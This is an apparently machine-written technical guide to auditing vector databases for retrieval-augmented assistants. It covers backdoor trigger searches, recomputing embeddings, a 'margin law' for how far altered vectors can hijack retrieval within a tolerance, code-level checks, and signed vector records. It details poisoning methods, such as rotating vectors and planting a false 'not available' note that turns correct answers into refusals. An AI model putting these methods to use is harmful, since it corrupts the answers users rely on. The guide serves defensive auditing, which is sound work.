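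In a trigger search, the auditor adds a candidate word to perhaps 100 unrelated queries and checks whether the same chunk keeps appearing. Some change is normal even when the retriever has no backdoor. In *RAGLeak* (2026), where the backdoor was in the language model, adding an emoji changed at least one of the top three results for 14% to 20% of queries. *EmoRAG* (2025) found that a few emoticons could disturb retrieval much more, across several widely used embedding models. A strong reaction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The auditor can test the same words on the second model to see whether it reacts the same way.

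An exhaustive search is possible only for simple triggers. Many older embedding models have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Testing each token on 100 queries would take 3 million embeddings, and testing every pair would take about 45 billion. A trigger can also be a topic or a natural phrase, which *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes as harder to detect than an odd word.

The auditor can narrow the search for triggers because a trigger does no harm until it appears in a real query or a stored document. Good candidates are rare words and phrases in the query log and in recently added outside documents. The auditor should test each candidate in chunks as well as in queries, since tests that only change the queries would miss a trigger that works from a planted document.

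## Checking stored vectors against their text

Even after an operator has approved an embedding model, the database may contain vectors that the model did not produce. To check, the auditor embeds each chunk's text again and measures the angle between the new vector and the stored one. If nobody has altered the stored vector, the angle should be close to zero.

In a survey of major vector databases, *VectorSmuggle* (2026) found no apparent built-in way to verify where stored embeddings came from.

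Untampered vectors often differ slightly from vectors recomputed from the same text, so an auditor has to tolerate some difference, and an attacker can alter vectors within that tolerance without failing the check. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, calculated how many queries a given tolerance exposes and found that tolerances that look strict expose many.

### Running the comparison

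The auditor has to embed exactly what the pipeline embedded. Some pipelines add a title or a fixed prefix to each chunk before embedding it, and with late chunking the auditor has to give the model the whole document. The auditor's settings must also match the pipeline's. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recording the model revision, tokeniser, truncation length, pooling (how the model combines its token vectors into one) and normalisation.

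A wrong setting usually changes many vectors at once, whereas a targeted attack may change only one. If thousands of vectors are off by similar amounts, the auditor should look for a configuration error or a partial re-index before suspecting an attack.

The comparison can't detect a rewritten chunk that has a correct vector for its new text, so the auditor also needs to compare the text with its source document.

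### Why honest vectors differ

Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds it to 1.01. An embedding model does millions of such additions, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different hardware groups them differently.

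The order can also change on a single machine, because servers process texts in batches and the software may split the sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that varying batch size is the main reason language model services give different results for the same input, on CPUs as well as GPUs.

When everything is held fixed, embedding the same text again usually produces the same vector. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) embedded the same texts five times with three models, and each model produced identical vectors every time. The software settings meant to guarantee this did not change the vectors. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, also got identical scores when they repeated a run exactly, though they tested text classifiers.

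Padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length, can have a larger effect than rounding. Kasa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 classifiers, which put the filler before the text, more filler gave every real token a higher position number, so the model received a different input for the same words. An embedding model with the same design could have the same problem, so the auditor should record how the pipeline pads its batches.

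Number formats matter more than any of this. Many systems run models with 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) because it is faster. In dynamic INT8, the software chooses the rounding step from the data. *Quantamination* (2026) gives the formula for a batch X:

step = (max(X) − min(X)) / 255

If the values in a batch run from −1 to 1, the step is 0.0078, and a value of 0.100 becomes 0.102. If another text's vector in the batch contains a value of 5, the step grows to 0.0235, and the same 0.100 becomes 0.094. One text's vector can therefore depend on which other texts were in its batch, unless the step is fixed in advance.

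The table converts several measured differences to angles, assuming vectors of length 1. TF32, FP16 and BF16 are number formats with fewer digits than FP32.

| What differed between the two runs | Angle between the vectors | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0° | Wang and Tallent |
| FP32 and TF32 | 0.02° | Wang and Tallent |
| FP32 and FP16 | 0.03° | Wang and Tallent |
| FP32 on x86 and ARM processors | Up to 0.04° | Feretzakis and Papaspyridis |
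| FP32 and BF16 | 0.36° | Wang and Tallent |
| FP32 and dynamic INT8 | 17° for the median text, over 25.3° for about one in 1,000 | Feretzakis and Papaspyridis |

Even the smallest of these differences rules out comparing hashes, because changing a single bit changes the hash completely. Gudur (2025), in *Valori*, ran the same MiniLM code on an x86 PC and an ARM laptop and found that all five numbers inspected from one vector differed, although the cosine similarity between the two machines' vectors stayed above 0.9999. Exact comparison works only if both sides' computations produce identical bits. *EigenAI* (2026) achieves this for language models by requiring a single GPU architecture. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that verifiers will need some tolerance when hardware or software may vary.

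A hosted model is harder to audit because the customer can't fix its settings. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user embedded the same short title twice with text-embedding-3-small. In about a quarter of attempts, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.968, an angle of 14.5 degrees. Another user made 100 calls with other texts and saw almost no variation. These are anecdotes, and the thread doesn't establish a cause. An auditor who sees such a gap should embed the text several more times and check whether the stored vector closely matches any of the results, which is much better than setting a tolerance of 14.5 degrees for every chunk.

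### The margin law

A typical check accepts a stored vector if its cosine with the recomputed one is at least a tolerance τ, meaning the angle between them is at most α = arccos τ. This maximum angle is 2.56 degrees for τ = 0.999 and 8.11 degrees for τ = 0.99.

Consider a query whose gold document ranks first. Let θ_g be the angle between the query and the gold document, and θ_c the angle between the query and the nearest competitor. The angular margin is m = θ_c − θ_g. An attacker who controls the stored vectors can turn the competitor towards the query by α and still pass the check. The competitor's angle falls to θ_c − α, or to 0 if α is larger than θ_c. No other permitted change brings it closer, and every other competitor starts further away. The competitor takes first place if

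θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as m < α

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law and describe such a query as hijacked. The share of queries that an attacker can hijack is therefore the share whose margin is smaller than the accepted angle:

exposure(τ) = (number of queries with m < arccos τ) / (number of queries)

In the meal allowance example, the current policy is 20 degrees from the question and the old policy is 25 degrees from it, so the margin is 5 degrees. With a tolerance of 0.999, the attacker can bring the old policy to 22.44 degrees, so the current policy still ranks first. With a tolerance of 0.99, the attacker can bring the old policy to 16.89 degrees, so it ranks first and the assistant quotes 30 euros. The tolerance must be above cos 5°, or 0.9962, to keep the current policy first.

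This assumes the attacker alters only one vector. An attacker who also turns the gold document's vector away from the query gains another α, and the condition becomes m < 2α. A tolerance of 0.999 then allows 5.13 degrees in total, just enough to hijack the meal question. The current policy moves to 22.56 degrees and the old one to 22.44. The exposure figures below assume a single change, so they understate what an attacker who can write to both records could do.

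### What the law leaves out

The law applies only when the gold document ranks first under honest vectors. In tests on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, it did so for 78% of answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with the smaller embedding model MiniLM. If 24.6% of those BGE-M3 queries are exposed, that is about 19% of all answerable questions. For the remaining 22% with BGE-M3, another document ranked first without any tampering.

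Each query is also counted separately. Turning one chunk's vector towards a question about food may turn it away from one about hotels, so a single altered index might not hijack every exposed query at once.

Duplicates inflate exposure at very small tolerances. If a corpus holds two copies of a document and the auditor has marked only one as gold, the margin is zero and any tolerance above zero exposes the query. But a document losing first place to its own copy harms nobody. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, 18 of the 23 BGE-M3 queries exposed at the level of floating-point noise were cases like this. Across five collections, exposure at that level reached 5.5%, but fell to at most 1.2% after Feretzakis and Papaspyridis excluded exact duplicates. Near-duplicates need individual judgement, because two versions of a policy may differ only in the amount, and swapping them would then matter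 a great deal.

The law concerns whether any competitor could take first place. An attacker who wants one particular chunk retrieved has a harder task, because that chunk may start much further from the query. The law also doesn't account for differences in recomputation, but these hardly matter unless the tolerance is about as small as they are.

First place may be the wrong measure for an assistant that passes five chunks to its language model, since the gold document could fall to second and still reach the prompt. The auditor can instead measure the gold document's margin over the fifth-nearest competitor, not the nearest. If that margin is less than α, an attacker can push the gold document out of the top five by altering only that document's vector.

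### How many queries a tolerance exposes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis simulated attacks on a set of 300 questions, and at every tolerance the attacks succeeded exactly as often as the law predicted. Because the law follows from geometry, this mainly confirms that they implemented it correctly. How small the margins are in practice has to be measured, and they did this on SQuAD with 3,648 queries for BGE-M3 and 3,301 for MiniLM.

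The table also includes an attacker who knows the target passage and other questions about it, but not how the user will word their question.

| Queries exposed at a tolerance of | 0.99999976 (0.04°) | 0.999 (2.56°) | 0.99 (8.11°) | 0.95 (18.19°) | 0.904 (25.31°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, wording known | 0.49% | 24.6% | 74.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| MiniLM, wording known | 0.24% | 16.8% | 54.7% | 91.9% | 98.4% |
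| BGE-M3, wording unknown | 0.05% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 62.2% | 81.2% |
| MiniLM, wording unknown | 0.03% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 30.8% | 44.0% |

A cosine of 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees, leaves more than half of the queries exposed. The median margin was 5.2 degrees with BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees with MiniLM, so the 5 degrees in the meal example is typical. On ArguAna the medians were only 2.1 to 3.2 degrees. A company therefore can't copy a safe tolerance from someone else's system.

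Not knowing the exact wording matters a lot at 0.999 and much less at the loosest tolerance. Users' questions are often predictable, so it is sensible to base an audit of important queries on the rows for known wording.

The tolerance of 0.904 comes from comparing INT8 and FP32 vectors for 1,745 text windows with MiniLM. It is the 0.1% quantile, so nearly all honest vectors pass. This tolerance also leaves 98% to 100% of queries exposed across the five collections. The BGE-M3 figures at this tolerance are hypothetical, since the researchers measured INT8 differences only for MiniLM.

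An auditor can avoid most of this problem by not comparing INT8 vectors with FP32 ones. Repeating the INT8 run with the same settings reproduced the original vectors bit for bit, but changing the batch size from 32 to 64 moved individual numbers by up to 0.03. If the operator's pipeline uses dynamic INT8, embedding one text at a time on both sides would stop other texts from affecting the result. Otherwise, the auditor needs a record of which texts shared a batch.

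### Compressed vectors

Large databases often store vectors in compressed form to save memory. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 levels (SQ8) or 16 levels (SQ4). Product quantisation (PQ) cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a codebook of typical pieces. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

A vector decoded from these codes is an approximation, so it differs from a fresh embedding even if nobody has altered it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each format at the largest difference they saw among unaltered vectors, which avoids all false alarms on their data. The ranges cover five collections and two models.

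| Storage | Largest honest angle | Queries exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.03° | 0% to 5.2% |
| SQ8 | 0.35° to 0.56° | 2.0% to 14.5% |
| SQ4 | 5.8° to 9.6° | 55% to 89% |
| PQ | 23° to 40° | 99.7% to 100% |
| Binary | 41° to 47° | 100% |

Tightening the tolerance would lower these figures but reject some untampered vectors. For PQ and binary codes, the differences that occur without tampering are several times larger than typical margins, so no tolerance is likely to give both few false alarms and low exposure.

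Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then attacked a PQ index of 57,638 financial documents built with FAISS, a widely used open-source library for vector search. For each of 60 queries, they altered the codes of one irrelevant document that had ranked between 11th and 60th, while keeping the decoded vector within the 38-degree tolerance. All 60 altered vectors passed the check. The irrelevant document reached first place for 25% of the queries (95% interval 16% to 37%).

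The margin law gave 100% exposure for the same index. This figure and the attack's 25% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the law is wrong. The law uses uncompressed vectors and the nearest competitor, while the attack used a document from further down the list, could choose only from the codebook's entries, and had to win under the index's own scoring. The attack also used a simple search method, so 25% is a minimum for what a better search could achieve.

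Some databases keep the original vectors as well as the codes. Checking the originals with a tight tolerance is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the codes are intact, and an attacker who alters only the codes can still change which chunks reach the shortlist.

### Effect on answers

To test whether altered vectors change answers, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a complete assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with the language model Qwen2.5-3B and 950 passages. They added a note with the false claim that the collection didn't contain the requested information. For each of 100 answerable questions, they gave the note the vector most likely to get it into the top three while passing the check.

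| Check on the vectors | Note in the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| FP32, tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| INT8 threshold, 0.904 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With the loose threshold, the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39. Almost all the lost answers became refusals, and the share of wrong answers barely changed, as expected with a note that the information is missing. The experiment didn't test a note with a false figure, which might have produced wrong answers instead.

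The 0.999 tolerance stopped this attack almost completely, even though it exposes a quarter of BGE-M3 queries under the margin law. The note was off topic and started far from most questions, so the 2.56 degrees of movement the tolerance allows wasn't enough to bring it into the top three. An attacker could much more easily use an outdated policy that is 5 degrees behind the current one. The test also used a separate altered context for each question, so it doesn't show that one altered database would spoil all the answers.

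### Checking the codes instead

Compressed vectors need a different comparison. Instead of decoding the stored codes and measuring an angle, the auditor can compress the fresh embedding in the same way and compare the two sets of codes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this code-level verification:

1. Embed the stored text with the approved model and settings.
2. Convert the new vector to codes with a trusted copy of the database's codebook or rounding levels.
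3. Mark an entry as ambiguous if the new value is so close to a boundary between two codes that floating-point noise could have moved it across. The width of this zone is called the guard band.
4. Accept the stored record only if every entry has the auditor's code, or is ambiguous and has the neighbouring code. Otherwise reject the record and log the difference.
5. Overwrite the codes of accepted records with the auditor's own.

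Suppose the levels for one entry are 0.01 apart, the boundary between code 1 and code 2 is at 0.015, and the guard band extends 0.0000003 on either side of it. If the auditor's value is 0.0137, only code 1 is acceptable. If it is 0.0149999, the auditor's code is still 1, but the entry is ambiguous, so a stored 2 also passes. Step 5 then changes the 2 to a 1.

Whether an entry is ambiguous depends on the auditor's own value. If it depended on the publisher's vector, an attacker could deliberately place values near boundaries to gain a choice of codes.

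This reverses the usual difficulty with compressed storage, where a coarse format's large decoding error forces a loose angular tolerance. Coarse codes have few boundaries, so tiny floating-point differences rarely change them. The table gives the share of honest vectors whose codes matched exactly when one side ran on a desktop's GPU and the other on its CPU.

| Storage | MiniLM, 57,638 documents | BGE-M3, 5,000 documents |
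|---|---|---|
| SQ8 | 99.0% | 91.3% to 91.5% |
| SQ4 | 99.94% | 99.5% |
| PQ | 99.995% to 99.997% | 100% |
| Binary | 99.991% | 99.94% |

Without a guard band, the SQ8 check would give about 570 false alarms in the MiniLM collection. With a band of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for MiniLM and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for BGE-M3, every honest vector passed the check, and the same widths worked on an Apple laptop. These widths were measured on particular samples, so an auditor should measure the noise between the two machines involved and repeat the measurement after any change of model, software or hardware.

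Code-level verification detected all 60 altered records in the FAISS attack. If the auditor skips step 5, an attacker can still choose between the two codes at each ambiguous entry, but overwriting the codes removes this choice. With the measured guard bands, choosing the codes let an attacker hijack no queries for MiniLM and at most 0.16% for BGE-M3.

Overwriting every record without checking it would make retrieval equally trustworthy and is the simplest option for a store of uncompressed vectors. The comparison is still useful because it shows which records were changed. An operator who only overwrites would repair the damage without learning that an ingestion job had been compromised.

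### What the check assumes

Code-level verification depends on a trusted codebook, because an attacker who can replace the codebook can make correct codes stand for the wrong vectors. The auditor should get the codebook from a source that the writer under audit can't change. The model must also be free of backdoors. The auditor still needs to recompute vectors that have a valid signature, because the signer may be the attacker.

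Each stored vector also has to belong to the right text, and nobody must be able to alter the store after the audit. Otherwise, someone with write access could swap two records' identifiers before the next query, making the audit result out of date.

The index that speeds up the search needs a separate test. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that rebuilding Elasticsearch's default vector index from the same material changed the results for 3 of 33 queries. Wang and Tallent rebuilt several kinds of FAISS index with fixed random seeds and got identical results each time. An auditor can run a sample of queries through both the production index and an exact search over the verified vectors, then compare the results. A few differences are normal with approximate search, but the auditor should investigate any document that the index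 consistently misses.

Gudur proposes storing vectors as fixed-point numbers, which lets two machines hold identical copies. This makes a database reproducible but doesn't check its vectors against their text. The conversion happens after embedding, so it would preserve an altered vector just as it would an unaltered one.

The evidence for code-level verification comes from one study, which used two embedding models, English text, and indexes without the extra search structures that large systems use. Its authors work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area. They have released their code and data, so other teams can repeat the tests.

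### What recomputation costs

Embedding the text again takes nearly all the time. On an Apple M2 laptop's GPU, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed 106 seconds for 57,638 documents with MiniLM and 462 seconds for 5,000 documents with BGE-M3. At those rates, 100,000 similar documents would take about three minutes with MiniLM and two and a half hours with BGE-M3.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a less encouraging conclusion in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. They planted vectors directly in a database and attached text of their choice, so checking the text would reveal little. Rebuilding the index left the planted vectors in place. Re-embedding the corpus removed them, but Li and colleagues consider that impractical to do often. Re-embedding their largest collection, which has 138 million documents, would take almost five months at the laptop's BGE-M3 rate. Both assessments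 are reasonable for the systems they describe, and an operator can find out whether regular re-embedding is practical for their own system by timing it on a few thousand chunks.

Embedding 1,745 text windows on the Raspberry Pi took 73 seconds in FP32. Verifying eight chunks a second while the language model was answering slowed the model by 23% to 31%, so the operator of a small device should schedule the check for when the device is idle.

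### Calculating exposure from a query log

The margin law lets an operator find out how many queries a tolerance would expose without altering any vectors:

1. Take a random sample of real queries with known gold documents.
2. Embed the corpus and the queries again with the approved model. The stored vectors won't do, because an attacker may already have changed them and with them the margins.
3. For each query, find the angles to the gold document and to its nearest competitor. If several documents are gold, use the closest.
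4. Set aside the queries whose gold document doesn't rank first, and report their number.
5. Subtract the two angles to get the margin, and count the share of margins below arccos τ for each tolerance under consideration.

For small angles, software should calculate the angle as 2 arcsin(‖q − d‖ / 2), with q and d scaled to length 1, because arccos loses precision when its input is near 1. An audit should separately count queries where only an exact copy of the gold document ranks above it.

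Suppose the gold document ranks first for 300 of 400 queries, and 45 of those have margins below 2.56 degrees. A tolerance of 0.999 then exposes 15% of the 300 (95% interval 11% to 20%), or about 11% of all 400. The operator should read the 45 queries. The tolerance may be acceptable if most of them involve two pages that give the same answer, but not if they include the query about the meal allowance.

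An operator without gold labels can use the gap between the first and second results instead. This gap shows how easily an attacker could change the top result, although it also covers queries that either document would answer.

The result helps the operator choose a method as well as a tolerance. The operator first measures the largest difference between honest vectors, which sets the loosest tolerance the check needs. If that tolerance exposes too many queries, changing it won't help. The operator should instead match the two pipelines more closely, switch to comparing codes, or replace the stored vectors with freshly computed ones.

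### Checking a sample or every vector

Auditors often check a random sample to save time, which works well when damage affects many records. If a fraction β of the vectors is altered, a sample of s vectors includes at least one altered vector with probability 1 − (1 − β)^s. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) uses this formula for checking stored files. In an example from *Auditable Versioned Data Storage Outsourcing* (2015), 20 random checks find damage to 10% of the data with 88% probability. A sample of a few hundred chunks should therefore reveal a partial re-index or a wrong model version.

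Checking a random sample of vectors is nearly useless against an attacker who alters only one. In a store of n vectors, a sample of s finds the altered one with probability s/n. In the FAISS collection of 57,638 documents, a sample of 3,000 would find it 5.2% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 95% of the store, and checking the rest would take little more work.

Checking a fresh random 1% of the stored vectors every week gives a 63% chance of finding a single altered vector within 100 weeks. Working through the store in order would check every vector in the same time with the same amount of work. Even then, an altered vector could affect answers for almost two years before it is checked. It is better to check each record when a writer adds or changes it, then run full checks as often as resources allow.

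Between full checks, the auditor can recompute embeddings for the top ten chunks retrieved for each important query. For 300 queries, this takes at most 3,000 embeddings. It covers every altered competitor that could affect those answers, since a competitor affects an answer only if the system retrieves it. The auditor should also check the known gold documents, because an attacker may have moved a gold document's vector away from its question, which would leave it out of the top ten.

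These probabilities hold only if the check detects every altered vector it examines. With the 38-degree tolerance from the PQ experiment, even a check of every record would have accepted all 60 altered records.

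## Signing vectors and recording their origin

Recomputing a vector can show that it doesn't match its text, but it can't show who stored the vector or whether someone has changed both the text and the vector. Operators can partly address this by signing each vector when they create it.

A hash is a short, fixed-length code that software calculates from any data. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. To make a digital signature, the signer computes it from the data and a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but can't use the public key to sign anything.

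### What VectorPin signs

Jascha Wanger of the company ThirdKey proposed VectorPin in May 2026, in *VectorSmuggle*. It attaches a small signed record, called a pin, to every vector. Wanger was mainly concerned with insiders who smuggle out confidential data by hiding it in tiny changes to vectors, but a pin also exposes changes meant to alter rankings. It contains:

- the hash of the source text
- the name of the embedding model, with an optional hash of its weights
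- the hash of the vector, with its number format and length
- the time of signing
- the identifier of the issuer's key
- the signature

The embedding service signs the pin as soon as the model produces the vector, before either reaches the database. The pin then stays with the vector, normally as metadata. A Pinecone record, for example, can have any number of metadata fields, according to Pinecone's *Data modeling*.

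To verify a record, software first looks up the issuer's public key in a list of trusted keys and checks the signature. It then hashes the stored text and vector and compares the results with the pin. The main failures are:

| Result | What the verifier found |
|---|---|
| Altered vector | The stored vector's hash differs from the one in the pin |
| Altered text | The stored text's hash differs from the one in the pin |
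| Wrong model | The pin names a different model from the one the operator expects |
| Forged signature | The signature doesn't fit the pin's contents |
| Unknown key | The issuer's key isn't on the trusted list |

An attacker who alters a vector could also replace the hash in the pin with the new vector's hash, but the signature would no longer match the pin. If the attacker signed the pin again with their own key, verification would show an unknown key, or a forged signature if they kept the original key's identifier.

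The signature check always runs, but the others run only if the calling software supplies the stored vector, the stored text or the expected model. *VectorSmuggle* presents this as a convenience, since a retrieval service can check only the signature and leave the rest to an audit. But a signature check alone would miss an attack that alters only the vector, because the pin stays intact. The auditor can test for this by changing one number in a vector on the staging copy and checking whether the retrieval service still passes the chunk to the language model. Even a full check at retrieval covers only the chunks the system retrieves, so the operator also needs a scheduled check of the whole store.

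Wanger recommends quarantining records with altered vectors, but suggests that a text mismatch may only require a new pin, because an ordinary pipeline change can cause one. The operator should compare the text with its source document before creating the new pin, since they might otherwise sign an attacker's edit.

### What a signature can and can't prove

Suppose the ingestion job signs the current meal policy, whose vector is 20 degrees from the employee's question. Someone with database credentials later rotates the vector to 26 degrees from the question, so that the old policy, at 25 degrees, ranks first. The stored vector's hash no longer matches the pin, and the verifier reports an altered vector. It would do so even if the attacker had changed only the last digit of one number, because a hash comparison has no tolerance. A check that recomputes the vector and compares it with a tolerance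 of 0.99 would accept the 6-degree change.

Suppose the attacker controls the ingestion job. The job takes the genuine text of the old policy, gives it a vector 19 degrees from the question instead of 25, and signs both. The hashes, model name and signature all pass verification, and the assistant quotes 30 euros. Recomputing the vector would reveal the 6-degree difference if the tolerance is tight enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found a similar limit in an earlier study of signed updates, where a poisoned update with valid signatures passed every check.

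*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats a signature as a link between an author's identity and a claim. In this model, the recipient first decides whether to trust the author, and can withdraw that trust if the claim turns out to be false. The signature on a malicious vector is therefore still useful to investigators, because it identifies the key used to sign it.

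Checking the signature shows whether a record has changed since a trusted keyholder approved it, and recomputing the vector shows whether it matches the text. An auditor can see the difference by making the following changes to a staging copy and running both checks on the stored text and vector.

| Change | Signature check | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a signed vector | Fails | Fails if the change exceeds the tolerance |
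| Replace the text and vector with a matching pair, without a trusted key | Fails | Passes |
| Sign a wrong vector with the ingestion job's key | Passes | Fails if the error exceeds the tolerance |
| Add a false page through normal ingestion | Passes | Passes |
| Restore an older signed version of a record | Passes | Passes |
| Delete a whole record | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

If a record passes both checks, its vector matches its text within the tolerance, and neither the vector nor the text has changed since a trusted keyholder signed them. The text may still be false or out of date, and other records may be missing.

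### Number formats, compression and re-embedding

A hash check raises a false alarm if the database returns the same vector in slightly different bytes. Suppose the ingestion job signs 64-bit numbers and the database stores 32-bit ones. A value of 0.1 comes back as 0.10000000149, and the verifier reports tampering. Some databases also scale each vector to length 1 on arrival, which changes the bytes but not the cosine rankings. The job should therefore convert the vector to the form the database stores before signing it.

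Text can cause the same problem, because Unicode has two ways to encode a letter such as "é". VectorPin converts text to one standard form before hashing it and fixes the order and spacing of the fields in a pin. ThirdKey tests its Python, Rust and TypeScript versions on shared examples so that each can verify pins made by the others. Before relying on alarms, the operator should sign a few thousand ordinary records, store them, read them back and confirm that they all pass.

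Compression after signing can break the check, depending on what the database returns. In the tests for *VectorSmuggle*, Qdrant with 8-bit compression still returned the original vectors, which would match a pin. FAISS with product quantisation returned approximations with a cosine similarity of 0.88 or 0.76 to the originals, depending on the compression level, and these could not match a hash of the originals. The operator could keep the signed originals elsewhere or sign the compressed codes, although version 1 of VectorPin accepts only 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point vectors. Even when the originals verify, the search may use compressed copies that the pin doesn't cover, and these need the code-level check described earlier.

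Changing the embedding model requires a new pin for every vector. The re-embedding job should first verify the old pin against the text, because otherwise it will embed and sign whatever text the database holds. Once the new index is complete, the verifier should accept only the new model's name. Any vector left over from the old model then fails verification for having the wrong model, which would expose a mixed index. This check can't detect the change if a provider changes a model but keeps its name. If the operator hosts the model, the optional hash of the weights solves this problem.

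### Key custody, deletion and replay

Anyone with the private key can sign any vector. *VectorSmuggle* recommends keeping the key in a managed service or hardware module that signs on request and never releases it. This prevents theft of the key, but a compromised ingestion job can still request signatures for bad vectors, so the service should log every request. The list of trusted public keys needs protection too, because an attacker who can add their own key to it can sign vectors without stealing an existing one.

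In a routine key change, the operator adds the new public key to every verifier, starts signing with the new private key, and removes the old public key after replacing the old pins. After a theft, the thief could keep signing valid pins for as long as verifiers accept the old key. The dates in the pins don't separate genuine records from forged ones, since the thief can write any date. The operator would need an independent log of signatures, or would have to check the texts against their sources, recompute the vectors and sign everything again.

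Deletion is harder to detect than alteration. If someone deletes the chunk with the 45-euro allowance, the assistant may quote 30 euros from an old policy that passes every check. To notice the loss, the operator needs to compare the store with a signed list of current records kept outside the database. An attacker could also delete only the pin and leave the chunk. The retrieval service should reject unsigned chunks, but an operator who is adding pins to an existing store may accept them for months.

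Replay means reusing a validly signed record in the wrong place or at the wrong time. In version 1 of VectorPin, a pin doesn't have to identify the record it belongs to, so someone could copy a text, its vector and its pin from one customer's collection to another's, and the copy would pass verification. The signer can prevent this by including record, collection and customer identifiers in the signed data, as long as the verifier checks that they match where it found the record.

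These identifiers don't stop someone from restoring an older version of the same record. Last year's meal policy may have a valid pin and the same identifier as this year's. Rejecting all pins older than a year would also reject every policy that hasn't changed in that time. A signed version number works better, but the verifier must store the latest number where the attacker can't reset it.

ThirdKey has since released version 2 of the protocol, which is incompatible with version 1. The standard verifier rejects version 1 pins, but operators can choose a verifier that accepts both versions while they migrate. *Module verifier* describes support for identifiers that protect against replay and validity periods for keys. Both are optional, so an auditor should check whether the operator's software uses them.

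The description in ThirdKey's *vectorpin* calls the software alpha and still refers to version 1, although the code in the same release uses version 2. Wanger's tests in *vectorpin 0.2.0* show that the program used to silently drop any extra field whose value wasn't text. An attacker could perhaps have added such a field to a signed pin without failing verification, and another program might then have trusted it. The new version rejects these pins.

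### Signed update packages

Signing a whole update makes it possible to control the order of changes as well as their content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis developed signed packages called knowledge packs for devices that work offline. In their earlier study, a Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages, so packs commonly include the vectors. Each pack also has a manifest that lists the chunks to add, replace or delete.

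The holder of a content key can add chunks, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from a minimum number of editors. If that number is two, someone who steals only the content key can't replace the 45-euro policy. The thief could still add a page that lists the amount as 90 euros, or a harmless text with a vector chosen to outrank the policy.

Each device also stores the version number of its current pack and rejects older packs, so an attacker can't restore last year's allowance by sending an old update. This check doesn't reveal whether someone is withholding a newer pack, because an offline device at version 42 can't detect that version 43 exists.

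The publisher can add entries to a public log but can't remove them unnoticed, which makes it harder to give different devices different histories. Suppose a compromised publisher creates two packs numbered 43, one with the correct allowance for most devices and one with a false figure for a single target. The target device keeps its own history and will reject a later log that conflicts with it, so the publisher can't quietly return the device to the common version. To discover the split early, someone still has to compare the entries that different devices received.

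These layered checks rejected all twelve structural attacks that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried in their later study. The result is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own design, and twelve chosen attacks can't establish a general success rate. The checks also don't show that a correctly signed vector matches its text, so the device still has to recompute the vector. Recomputing may take much less time than the 29-minute figure suggests, since the same type of device embedded text much faster in the later study.

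### Vendor support and SFO Museum's signed vectors

Most operators would have to add signature checks themselves. *VectorSmuggle* surveyed the documentation of Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS in May 2026 and found no built-in vector integrity check in any of them. The first five offer access control and encrypted connections. The pgvector extension inherits both from the PostgreSQL database. These controls don't apply to FAISS because it is a software library.

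Wanger also proposes the remedy for this gap and hopes that a database vendor will adopt it, so an independent survey would be stronger evidence. Pinecone's *Models* lists deletion protection and an encryption key among the settings for an index in the July 2026 interface, but no vector integrity check. This fits the survey's finding, although a check on individual records might not appear among the index settings. Vendors may have added features since May, so auditors should ask the vendor of the database they are auditing.

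SFO Museum, at San Francisco International Airport, already signs vectors that it publishes for images in its collection. *Asserting claims* (cope, 2026) describes vectors as practically impossible to check by eye. The signatures let people confirm that their downloaded copies match what the museum published. They are stored in a separate file, where each row gives the data provider, the image's identifier, the model, a hash of the vector's record and the signature. The row has no separate hash of the image, so it can't reveal a changed source the way a VectorPin record can.

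The museum considered C2PA, an industry standard for signing media files, but C2PA doesn't support files of vectors, and a search found no suitable certificate for less than $500 a year. The museum instead uses a certificate meant for websites, which some verification tools may reject. It has also saved its public keys in the Internet Archive, so recipients can check them there if someone tampers with the museum's site.

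SFO Museum still describes the vectors as experimental, and it hasn't signed the ones it made from other museums' images. Its verification tool checks the downloaded file, so an operator should run the tool before importing the vectors. Later changes inside the operator's database would need a separate check.

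## Screening passages and vectors for anomalies

A false page that enters through normal ingestion passes both the signature check and recomputation. Operators can look for such pages with screening tools, which score each passage or vector by how unusual it is and hold the highest-scoring ones for review. Each tool detects only certain kinds of anomaly, and all of them flag some genuine documents.

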